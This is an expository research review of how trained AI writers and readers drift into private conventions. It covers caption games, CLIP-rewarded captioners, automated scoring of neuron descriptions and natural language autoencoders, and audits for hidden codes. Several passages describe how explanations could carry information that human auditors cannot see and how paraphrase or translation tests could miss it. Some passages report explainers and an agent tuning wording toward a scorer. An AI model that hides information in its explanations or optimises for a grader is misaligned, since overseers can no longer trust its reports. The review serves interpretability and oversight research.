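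Pragmatic drift, the closest laboratory case of misreading, is a gap between what a person and a trained AI reader conclude from the same message. No measurement of the text alone can detect it, because the text may be fluent and true. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore estimate it by subtracting human accuracy from the AI reader's.

One experiment tested whether pragmatic drift could occur without the other kinds. For each target picture, the writer could only choose among up to five captions that people had written for it, so every message was grammatical English and true of the target. When training adjusted only the rule for choosing a caption, people scored 92% and the trained reader 88%. When training could also adjust the part of the writer that processes images, the trained reader rose to 92% and people fell to 90%. When it could adjust the reader's image processing too, the trained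 reader reached 96% and people fell to 88%.

In one of the test pairs, the writer chose the caption "Mike has a hat". This was equally true of both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the trained reader picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the writer and reader had come to use the caption for something more specific, perhaps that Mike's hat is yellow, or that the picture is slightly darker. This could happen if the writer began by choosing the hat caption a little more often for dark pictures. The reader could learn this pattern, and the writer would then get more reward for following it consistently. Eventually the caption would indicate brightness, although every word in it kept its ordinary meaning. The extra information is in which true sentence the writer chose, and an outsider has no way to recover it.

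The measured effect was modest. If these figures also rest on 400 human choices each, the fall from 92% to 88% is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, but the final eight-point gap between the two readers is larger than that. At 88%, people still did better than with a caption chosen at random from the same set (81%).

Someone playing this game can see both pictures and notice that the caption fits either one, but an auditor reading a description of a model's internal state has no second state to compare it with. A true but misleading description would therefore probably look complete to the auditor.

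### Fixed readers and shared readers

The simplest countermeasure is to stop the reader from learning. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a reader on the most distinctive human captions, froze it, and used it to reward new writers. People's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% with the writer that had the KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% with the writer that only chose among a frozen captioner's sentences. Their accuracy hardly changed with the writer that predicts the reader's pick. With the writer trained on captions and the game together, it fell from 71% to 68%, even though the frozen reader scored 80% on the same messages. A writer can still exploit a frozen reader's quirks, as Lewis and colleagues' negotiator did.

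*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* lets the reader learn, but trains it with several writers at once. In the game with "push red" and "push blue", a single writer and reader can end up swapping the two meanings. The paper adds a second writer whose task pairs the same observations with the opposite buttons. If the writers start out alike, their early mistakes push the shared reader in opposite directions and cancel out. The outcome then depends on the reader's initial lean toward English. The paper proves that the swap never happens if the reader starts with that lean, but the proof covers only networks with a single adjustable number each.

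The paper also tests the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game. An instructor picks one of 500 human-written orders, and an executor turns it into moves. As in the experiment with fixed captions, the wording can't drift, so any change must be in how the executor interprets the orders. The paper compares an executor trained with one instructor to an executor shared among three instructors, each playing under slightly different rules. It then pairs each executor with an unfamiliar instructor trained only to imitate people.

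| Executor | Training | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one instructor | Standard | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Trained with one instructor | Three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Shared among three | Standard | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Shared among three | Three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% |

The shared executor wins more often with the imitator, but it also wins more often in general. The gap between the two instructors, which might reflect private conventions, shrinks only from 17 points to 16 with standard training and from 28 to 23 with longer training. It seems more worrying that the gap grows with longer training. Part of the gap, though, comes from the imitator being a weaker strategist rather than from misreading.

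A more direct test is to order a particular unit and see what the executor builds. The shares of wrong units, summed over all unit types, come to 2.98 for the executor with one instructor and 1.98 for the shared executor. Training reinforced some of these errors because they helped win games. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen won more often.

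The same paper briefly describes another approach, the seeded iterated learning of Lu and colleagues (2020). They periodically train a student network on messages that the reward-trained network produced.

### Captions written for a model reader

Image captions are a more realistic test, because the models that write them are pretrained on large collections of human text and the model that reads them is often widely used. The reader is usually CLIP, an OpenAI network that scores how well a text matches an image.

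Models and people can differ in which text helps them, even when the writer was not trained on the reader's score. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP sets of ten frames from the same video scene, along with a caption for one of them. CLIP found the right frame 17.4% of the time with captions that people had written specifically to set it apart, and 27.9% of the time with captions from an off-the-shelf captioner that had never seen the other frames. The captioner's captions are fluent but look vague or wrong, such as "a picture of a kitchen with a bunch of televisions on it" for one frame.

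Dessì and colleagues then gave both kinds of caption to people. On a subset of the frames, people chose correctly 54.3% of the time with the human captions and 12.8% with the machine captions, where guessing would give 10%. CLIP scored 50% on the same subset with the machine captions, but only because Dessì and colleagues built the subset from equal numbers of CLIP's successes and failures. CLIP's 27.9% on the full set is the fairer comparison, and it is still more than twice the 12.8% that people scored.

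The writer and reader in this experiment had never trained together, but both used CLIP's image encoder, so they probably shared associations from the start that people lack. To be independent, a reader may need to differ from the writer in its components as well as its training.

Training a captioner on CLIP's score can make its captions easier for CLIP to match to images but worse as English. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, took a captioner that had learned to imitate human captions and rewarded it for captions that CLIP rated as similar to the image. A CLIP model then ranked the right image first for 42.5% of these captions, compared with 29.5% for human captions and 21.8% for the captioner before this training. But the training also added stray words to the text. For example, a caption about planes at an airport ended in "motion position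 area motionn".

Cho and colleagues fixed most of this by training CLIP's text encoder to tell human captions from scrambled ones and adding that judgement to the reward. Retrieval fell to 35.8%, still above the rate for human captions. When people compared the repaired captions with the imitation captioner's, they preferred the repaired ones 49% of the time and the others 42%, with the rest ties. They judged which caption was better but did not have to use it to find an image.

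Text written for one model can look odd to people and still be usable by other models. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, trained a network to turn an image into text that an existing text-to-image model could use to rebuild the image. They call the result a "scrambled caption", a jumble of phrases about what the picture contains. Other image generators and language models could use it too, so the words must have kept much of their ordinary meaning.

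The strongest contrary case comes from largely the same group as *Communication breakdown*, using the same captioner and reader. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained the captioner to help a frozen CLIP pick the target out of 100 images. They then gave people 500 sets of ten similar images. People found the target 36.2% of the time with captions from before this training and 47.6% with captions from after it. Training on a model's score made the captions more useful to people, even though the reward included no human judgement.

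The trained captions also beat the human-written ones, which gave 42.8%, but that comparison is weaker. With 500 sets the difference could be chance, and the human captions were alt-text from web pages, often uninformative away from the page. The captioner had learned to reproduce one of them, "digital art selected for the #", word for word, but after training it wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The adjectives most typical of the trained captions were colours such as red, green and blue, while those most typical of the human captions were words like "new", "other" and "musical". Captions could help without being completely accurate. One called an avatar a bird, but its mention of a pink nose led people to the right image.

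Both methods started with a fluent captioner and rewarded it with CLIP's scores, but Cho and colleagues' captioner ended up writing garbled text, while Dessì and colleagues' wrote plainer English. Neither paper isolates the cause. One difference is that Cho and colleagues' captioner moved further from human captions. Its score on CIDEr, which measures overlap with them, fell from 110 to 11, while the other captioner's fell from 87 to 55. Dessì and colleagues trained theirs in very small steps, and the reward for telling images apart may also have left less to gain from padding. They credit the fluent starting point for the lack of garbled text, but Cho and colleagues' captioner had also started by imitating human captions.

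The drop from 87 to 55 is still a large departure from human text, and here it was an improvement. Resemblance to human writing is a poor substitute for testing whether people can use a text, particularly when the human writing was not very good. Dessì and colleagues suspect that training against harder distractors can overfit to the quirks of the frozen reader. They also tested the trained captions on nearly identical frames, like those on which people had failed in 2022, but with CLIP as the only reader.

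Lazaridou and colleagues' table shows a smaller benefit of the same kind. People's accuracy rose from 78% to 86% when the writer chose among a frozen captioner's sentences by predicting the reader's pick. In both cases the captions had been too vague for the task, and the writer was rewarded for saying what was distinctive. When the original text leaves out something that both readers could use, rewarding the writer with a model's score can lead it to add the missing information in plain words.

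### From small games to present language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues' translators had a single layer of 256 units and had learned their English from a collection of translated talks. The largest networks that wrote messages were captioners, some of them built on GPT-2. A current language model has been trained on vastly more text, which ties it much more strongly to the ordinary meaning of "child". We can therefore infer little from the speed at which "punk" replaced "child" about how quickly, or whether, a current model would make the same change.

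The mechanism behind "Mike has a hat" depends less on network size. It requires several true sentences to choose from and a reader that can learn from the choice. A larger model has many more true sentences to choose from and could probably sustain subtler conventions without losing fluency. Larger models may therefore be less prone to structural drift and more capable of pragmatic drift, but none of these experiments varies model size enough to test this.

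The tasks are also much easier than explaining a network. Picking one of two pictures takes one bit of information, and picking one of ten takes about 3.3. Rebuilding an activation takes far more, so there is more to gain from packing extra distinctions into the text. The pictures show familiar things such as tents and hats. English has established words for these, and a person can check the words by looking at the picture, but many internal states probably have no such words.

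The human tests measure only how often people choose correctly. People did not score below chance in any of them, as they would if the messages consistently led them to the wrong answer. The failures look more like messages that gave people no useful information. Such failures incur a smaller log loss than misleading messages do, but accuracy alone can't show which kind occurred, because a wrong guess and a confident wrong answer get the same score.

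## Model-scored descriptions of neurons and features

Models have written and graded millions of descriptions of neurons and features, but researchers rarely replace the model reader with a person and measure the difference, as they could in the communication experiments. The evidence comes mostly from comparing one score with another, and from a few studies in which people wrote or judged the descriptions.

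### Simulation scoring, step by step

Bills and colleagues use GPT-4 as both the explainer, which describes a neuron, and the simulator. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills's group ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and took the explainer's examples from the 20 that activated the neuron most.

For each token of a new text, the simulator assigns a probability to every activity level from 0 to 10. The prediction is the average level, weighted by those probabilities, so a simulator that gives 6 and 8 a 50% probability each predicts 7. The invented example below has five tokens and two competing descriptions.

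| Token | Real activity | Predicted from "deadlines for handing in work" | Predicted from "days of the week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| due | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| by | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Friday | 7 | 8 | 10 |

The score is the Pearson correlation between real activity *a* and predicted activity *s*:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are the averages over the tokens. For "deadlines" this gives 56 / √(60 × 56), or about 0.97. For "days of the week" it gives 30 / √(60 × 80), or about 0.43. In practice the calculation covers many passages at once.

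The formula doesn't use the description itself, so any wording that leads the simulator to the same five numbers scores 0.97, whether or not a person could read it. Correlation also ignores scale, so predictions half as high throughout would score the same. A description has to convey where the neuron is more or less active, but it can leave out how strongly it responds.

Most descriptions scored poorly on this test. The average score was about 0.15. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons, out of 307,200, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and said that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

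Bills's group tested for steganography, or hidden writing, by checking whether people preferred the explanations that scored well. Atkinson and Feucht report that people did. This is good evidence about descriptions from GPT-4, which was prompted rather than trained against the score. It is weaker evidence about a trained explainer, because training could produce descriptions that score well for reasons absent from the sample people judged.

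Contractors also wrote explanations, and OpenAI judged GPT-4's to be worse than theirs. In later studies, the models' explanations did better than the human ones.

Bills and colleagues also tried to raise the scores. In one method, GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised the description after seeing the neuron's activity on them. Another method changed the thing being described. They started with a random mixture of neurons, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the mixture so that its activity better fitted the simulator's predictions, and repeated the cycle. In one layer, the average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's single neurons. So choosing something easier to describe can raise the score without any improvement in the wording.

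### Descriptions that are too broad

EleutherAI illustrates a weakness of simulation scoring with a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every case where the feature is active, so it has high recall, but it also covers "bus stop", so it has low precision. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has high precision but low recall, since it misses "won't stop". Simulation scoring gives the narrow description a lower score, because a simulator using the broad one can mark every "stop" as active and still reach a high correlation.

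The reason is the choice of test passages. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) work through a similar case in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The test uses ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activity and five drawn at random. The false half of the description lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the half-wrong description can get a perfect score.

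An over-broad description gives human readers a partly false belief about the feature, even though the language has not drifted. The words have their ordinary meanings, and readers understand them correctly.

*Detection* and *fuzzing* are scores that take less compute and cover more text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* treats a description as a rule for sorting passages into active and inactive, and detection tests directly how well a scorer can sort passages with it. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether they are the tokens that activate the feature. For a feature that responds to idioms, a correct mark might surround "over the moon", and an incorrect one might surround "and he was" in the same sentence.

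Fuzzing and detection each cost less than a fifth as much as the cheapest form of simulation, so researchers can afford to test weak activity as well as strong. For each feature, the paper used 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activity range, and 100 inactive ones. The two scores also reveal different mistakes. A description that identifies the right words but the wrong contexts tends to score higher on fuzzing than on detection.

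Detection and fuzzing both do little to catch the overly broad description "stop". Few inactive passages chosen at random contain the word, so the description passes detection. It also passes fuzzing, because the incorrectly marked tokens are chosen at random and are almost never "stop". EleutherAI concedes that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision and proposes using near misses from similar features instead. It also tried asking a model to write ten new passages that fit a description. For a significant fraction of descriptions, the passages failed to activate the feature.

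### Stricter tests of high-scoring descriptions

Huang's group tested precision directly on 300 neurons, chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the collection. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron became active. They also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron was active and checked whether those tokens fitted the description.

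The neurons were active on 64% of the items that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the items that activated them fitted the descriptions. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to colour words, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

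Huang and colleagues combined the two percentages into a single measure for each neuron and compared it with the original score. The correlation was −0.1. This is limited evidence against the original score, because every neuron in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with, and because the test counted any activity above zero, while the explainer had seen mainly strong activity. However, a user who reads "days of the week" isn't told about either restriction and would expect the neuron to respond to "Thursday".

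They then tested whether the network uses each neuron for the concept its description names. For a neuron labelled as responding to years, for example, one can give the network "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activity with its value for another year, and see whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence that the network used the neurons this way.

They also question whether ordinary English suits the job. Readers differ, for example, on whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. One remedy would be for explainers to learn to write a restricted form of English with fixed meanings. But people would then need special training to read the explanations, they argue, and a programming language might serve better. Choosing precision could therefore leave researchers with a specialist code, which is the outcome people fear from training, although this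 code would be documented.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) raises a different doubt. A randomly initialized network has had no training, so it has learned no concepts. Descriptions of features extracted from such networks can still score well, because even random weights turn different words into different activations. A feature can therefore respond reliably to one word, and a description naming that word is true. The high score shows that the description fits the inputs that activate the feature, but it can't show that the network learned the concept or uses it.

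A score based on intervention seems better at distinguishing features of a trained autoencoder from those of a random one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* describes a method that strengthens a feature while the network writes, then measures how much more probable the feature's description becomes to a model that has read the output. Features from the trained autoencoder scored higher. Some features with poor fuzzing scores also did well, because their activations share an effect on the output rather than a kind of input text.

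### What people make of the descriptions

The same paper compared its scores with human judgement. People saw each description next to a passage with the active tokens marked and rated the fit on a four-point scale, from unrelated to a full account of the activity. Over 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Model scores are therefore a fair guide to how people rate ordinary descriptions. However, the raters could already see which tokens were active, and judging whether a description fits is easier than using it to make predictions.

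Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, came closer to having people do the simulator's task. Paid online raters read a description of a neuron from an image-classification network, looked at 15 images and selected those that matched it. The researchers then correlated the selections with the neuron's real activity. They estimated that a study this accurate would have cost about $108,000 with ordinary methods. Theirs cost $720 because they chose the most informative images and combined ratings more carefully. This lower cost weakens the argument that only models are cheap enough to be readers.

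They compared five ways of producing descriptions for 100 neurons from each of two networks. The automated scorer was SigLIP, which, like CLIP, rates how well a text matches an image. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with the human column based only on the raters' answers.

| Method | Source of the description | SigLIP's score | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | A fixed list of concepts, chosen with SigLIP's help | 0.241 | 0.178 |
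| CLIP-Dissect | Chosen with CLIP's help | 0.190 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | Category labels from the image collection | 0.187 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Free text from a language model | 0.153 | 0.158 |
| MAIA | Free text from a language-model agent | 0.140 | 0.122 |

The same method ranks first in both columns, even though it relies on the network that did the automated scoring. In this test, choosing words by a model's judgement gave people the most useful descriptions, but the words came from a fixed list of concepts, so the descriptions could not contain garbled text or invented codes. Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth in the automated scoring and second with people, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect with people is well within the margin of error. On the second network, people and SigLIP ranked all five methods in the same order.

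Oikarinen and colleagues were surprised that the two methods based on language models did not beat the simpler ones. They suspect that these methods use only the strongest activity and so produce descriptions that are too specific. The raters had an error rate of about 13% and no special expertise, which may favour short, familiar descriptions. Oikarinen repeats in the supplement to a later paper, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), that more complex descriptions may need expert raters.

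### Experts who score worse than a model

Parkhamchuk and Payne had people write the descriptions in a project from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. They first checked descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for this task, on the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for the small model Gemma-2-2B. They judged 19 of the 50 (38%) to be failures.

Only three of these failures concerned readability. One description used 89 words to list weekday markers and time-range tokens when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. Seven descriptions were too broad or too narrow, two were factually wrong, and seven described the inputs of a feature that is better explained by its effect on the output. The 38% figure therefore mostly reflects problems with truth and coverage. By the same count, 6% of the descriptions were hard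 for people to use.

They then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses, for example by writing sentences that should not activate a feature. They also had interpretability researchers use a full set of tools to describe features. Descriptions from the three sources compare as follows on 27 features.

| Writer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
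| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The study's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This mixes two measures, since the experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages, but the experts score far lower on both. The gap nearly closes only on the embedding score, which measures how similar a description is to each passage without using a language model to apply the description. However, this score is a poor guide to human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.32 in EleutherAI's data.

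The experts may have explained the features worse. Their descriptions scored best on only one of the 27 features. The experts tried to cover weak activity, which is noisy, and some of the patterns they reported there may not be real. Nobody gave the descriptions to other people, so the belief that the experts' versions are better rests on Parkhamchuk and Payne's own criteria.

The other reading is that the scorer works better with model wording, and some individual cases support this. Delphi's description of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's description, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A careful reader should do about equally well with either, because any passage containing "so far" fits both. The reader would lose points with the longer description only on inactive passages containing "thus far" or "to date", which are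 rare in a random sample. Most of the 38-point gap probably comes from how the scorer handled a longer sentence with several conditions.

The easiest features also support this. On the five features where a single token accounted for at least half of all activity, the experts averaged 70.0% and Delphi averaged 89.5%. Specialists with a full set of tools are unlikely to have misunderstood features this simple. The same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring.

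A third factor fits neither interpretation. An expert's explanation that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. The expert had described the feature's effect on the output, but detection measures how well an explanation identifies the inputs that activate the feature. Even a perfect reader could therefore lose points using the expert's explanation.

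Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how high any description can score. The experts' low scores don't support this very well, since the experts weren't trying to score high. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the best-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached any such limit.

The agent's behavior is more informative about the effect of scoring. As the researchers revised its instructions, its descriptions came to resemble Delphi's, because that style scored well. On one feature, it tried 45 rephrasings for a gain of 2%, without investigating any further. It rarely used its tool for testing effects on the output, and those tests could not raise the score. Yet its descriptions were typically shorter and more readable than Delphi's. Scoring seems to have led the agent to include fewer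 qualifications and causal effects, while leaving its language plain.

### Explainers selected or trained on the score

Choi and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which the human writer was also trying for a high score. Four experts wrote descriptions of some neurons, and the one who consistently scored higher, a member of the team, then described 100 more. This expert could check each attempt with the simulator and revise it, and made about three attempts per neuron, while the explainer model made 25.

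| Simulator | Model's descriptions | Expert's descriptions | Neurons on which the model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Untrained, given instructions only | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The model's lead is small here, and some of it must come from having more attempts, since the best score rises steadily with the number of tries. The scores are not comparable with those of Parkhamchuk and Payne, but the contrast suggests that a large part of the gap they found arose because the experts were writing for people. The model also kept its lead with the untrained simulator in the second row, which had never learned from the explainer's output, so the lead doesn't depend on conventions shared only by one writer and one reader.

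Such conventions could have arisen because of how the simulator was trained. Choi and colleagues first trained a version to predict activity from randomly chosen descriptions. They used that version to rank new descriptions, then trained the final simulator on the highest-ranked ones. They used the final simulator to select the descriptions on which they trained their explainer. The explainer and simulator each learned from text that the other had helped to produce, a short, slow form of co-adaptation. The simulator always had to predict real activity, but nothing required it to interpret words as a person would. Choi and colleagues warn that it may have learned patterns that people cannot interpret, and may favour descriptions that are less clear to them. They suggest training a simulator to predict what people would expect from a description.

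The examples they publish show no sign of this. For one neuron, the top-scoring description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a few sample phrases, and the expert's description was nearly the same. For another neuron, selecting by score helped human readers. Among five candidates, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and one beginning "mentions of stability, reliability" scored 0.08. The winner, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". It looks the strangest of the three, and a rule that preferred normal-looking text would have rejected it, but it gives a person the right idea, while the more natural descriptions are wrong.

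Later work trains explainers on a larger scale. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to take one of its own features as input and write the description listed for it in a public database. On features it had not seen in training, its descriptions had an average simulator score of 45.1 out of 100, compared with 43.3 for the database's own descriptions. Li and colleagues attribute the higher score to errors in the database. Their review of 100 apparent failures supports this, since they traced only 27 to the explainer and most of the rest to wrong labels, inconsistent grading or features that are rarely active.

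This explainer was trained to imitate existing descriptions and received no reward from the simulator, so its training gave it little push away from ordinary English. The simulator was trained on descriptions from the same database, which may favour that style. People took part in the scoring only by checking another model's ratings of similarity between descriptions in 200 cases, and they agreed with 81% of the ratings. *SAEExplainer* does train its explainer on a score, but the score doesn't come from a simulator.

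None of these studies establishes whether selecting descriptions by score made them harder for people to read or use. Choi and colleagues raise the possibility but don't test it. Bills and colleagues' human check used descriptions from before any such training, and the crowd study compared methods without varying how strongly each one had optimized its score. Feldhus and Kopf note that human evaluation is less common in this field than in neighbouring areas of language research.

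The missing experiment would be fairly simple. A model would write 50 descriptions of each neuron. One group of people would get the highest-scoring description, another would get one chosen at random, and both would predict where the neuron will be active. If selection helps people as much as it helps the simulator, the first group should do clearly better. Repeating the test after each round of training would show whether the advantage lasts. The test passages would have to include near misses such as "bus stop", because otherwise people could do well with descriptions that are much too broad.

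## Training a model to describe its internal states to another model

The text in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has to stand in for the thousands of numbers in an activation, whereas a description of a neuron only has to predict one number per token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026 and applied it to three of the company's Claude models. Joint training of this kind led Lee and colleagues' small translators to use "punk" to mean "child", and NLAs show how it affects much larger models that know English far better.

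### The round trip

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The original, called the target model, stays fixed. One training step runs as follows:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token. They use a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted where the numerical code for one word would normally go. It never sees the original text. It writes several alternative explanations, each made of four or five short passages.
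3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off after the chosen layer, receives one explanation at a time and turns it into a list of numbers.
4. The training program adjusts the reconstructor by ordinary regression, so that its output moves closer to the real activation.
5. The program adjusts the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that explanations that led to a close reconstruction become more likely.

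Both adjustments aim to reduce the same loss:

L = E_h E_z [ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

Here *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is an explanation from the verbalizer, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The squared double bars mean the squared distance between *h* and R(z), and E means an average. The verbalizer can only reduce this distance by choosing different words, and its reward for an explanation is minus the logarithm of the error. The reward treats the reconstructor as fixed within a step, but by the next step the reconstructor has learned from the verbalizer's latest wording, which makes co-adaptation possible.

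Fraser-Taliente's group reports progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output this average would get 0, and a perfect one would get 1. Suppose activations had only two entries, and there were four of them:

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
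| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| (0, 1) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.08 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| (0, −1) | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.08 |

The squared distances average 0.24. The average activation, (0, 0), is at a squared distance of 1 from each of the four activations, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/1 = 0.76.

This calculation doesn't include the explanations themselves, so four strings of gibberish or four false sentences would also get 0.76 if they led the reconstructor to the same numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They expected that this could go wrong if the verbalizer wrote uninterpretable text that the reconstructor could still decode, or if it repeated the original input. They also list text that only seems interpretable as a limitation.

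### Keeping the text in English

The first of these failures occurred in early experiments. When the researchers skipped the warm start (supervised training on ordinary prose before reinforcement learning), some runs ended in garbled text even though FVE kept rising. The paper gives no examples or figures for these runs, but they are still the most direct evidence that a large pretrained model can drift into gibberish under this reward, because the reward did nothing to stop it. However, a fresh copy of the target model has never had an activation in place of a word, and its first explanations are already nonsense, so these runs don't quite show good English decaying.

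The warm start deals with this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets cut off at random points and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This training alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The lists are written as short paragraphs with topic headings, a style that persists through all later training. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt is leading, since Claude has to imagine another model's processing, and that this introduces unknown biases.

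Training also includes a KL penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting from its wording at the end of the warm start, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found keeps the explanations fluent. Because the penalty holds the text close to Claude's summaries, it also helps preserve any faults in them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) concludes that the warm start and the penalty, not the reconstruction objective, keep the explanations in English.

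With both measures in place, the text stayed in English and FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. The rise was roughly linear with the logarithm of training steps, so each equal gain took several times as much training as the one before. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors.

Writing quality fell steadily throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they never rewarded good writing, and say it matches their own impression of the later explanations. These consist of fragments and invented quotations. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit several times, and Opus did end the couplet with "rabbit". But the same explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which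 isn't in the prompt.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and counted defects such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and filler. By the second half of training, the average explanation had 0.7 to 1.0 more defects than after the warm start. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A person would learn that the text is about somebody's real name, but would otherwise be misled or confused. But two of the three invented surnames end like the real one, and a reconstructor might be able to use that resemblance.

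Better reconstruction may be possible without the decline. The researchers used a logarithm in the verbalizer's reward to handle a few very large errors in one model, but later found they no longer needed it for that. In informal experiments without it, training was slower and one set of measures was slightly worse, but writing quality and coherence were substantially higher at the same FVE. The logarithm gives as much reward for reducing an error from 0.2 to 0.1 as for reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2. It may therefore keep strongly rewarding small, late improvements, which could be the ones that harm readability most. Lek's group also reports less decline with a different kind of reconstruction reward.

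### Tests for a hidden code

Explanations in English can still carry information in ways no person would notice, such as in the order of the passages. Fraser-Taliente's group tested for this by altering finished explanations and giving them to the reconstructor again. If an alteration preserves the meaning but FVE drops sharply, the reconstructor must have relied on something other than the meaning.

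| Change to the explanation | What it should destroy | Effect on FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the passages | A code in their order | Small drop |
| Paraphrase | A code in particular words or phrases | Small drop |
| Translate into French | A code in English spelling or wording | Small drop |
| Rewrite to be coherent | Contradictory claims | Substantial drop |
| Summarize in two or three sentences | Most of the detail | Substantial drop |

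The small drops did not grow during training, but the two substantial ones may have grown in the later stages. The researchers conclude that there is little evidence of hidden coding, because summaries and coherent rewrites remove information, which would by itself lower FVE.

That is a fair reading, but the same drop would occur if the verbalizer had learned to put information into contradictions. A coherent rewrite of the Grizzell explanation would keep at most one of the three names. If the reconstructor had been combining all three as clues to the spelling of the real name, the rewrite would remove information that a human reader could not have used. To separate the two possibilities, an independent reader could answer questions about the original text, first from the full explanation and then from the summary. If the reconstructor loses much more than the independent reader does, it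 was probably using information that other readers can't use.

The small drops are also good evidence against codes in spelling, word order and exact phrasing, but only weak evidence against shifted meanings. Suppose a verbalizer and reconstructor had come to use "Roman emperors" to mean deadlines. A French translation would turn this into "empereurs romains", which a multilingual reconstructor would probably treat in much the same way, so the code would survive. A convention like the one behind "Mike has a hat", where the information lies in which true statement the writer chose, would survive too. Among outside audits, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found private codes in small artificial NLAs, while *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which also used paraphrase, found no sign of one in a released NLA.

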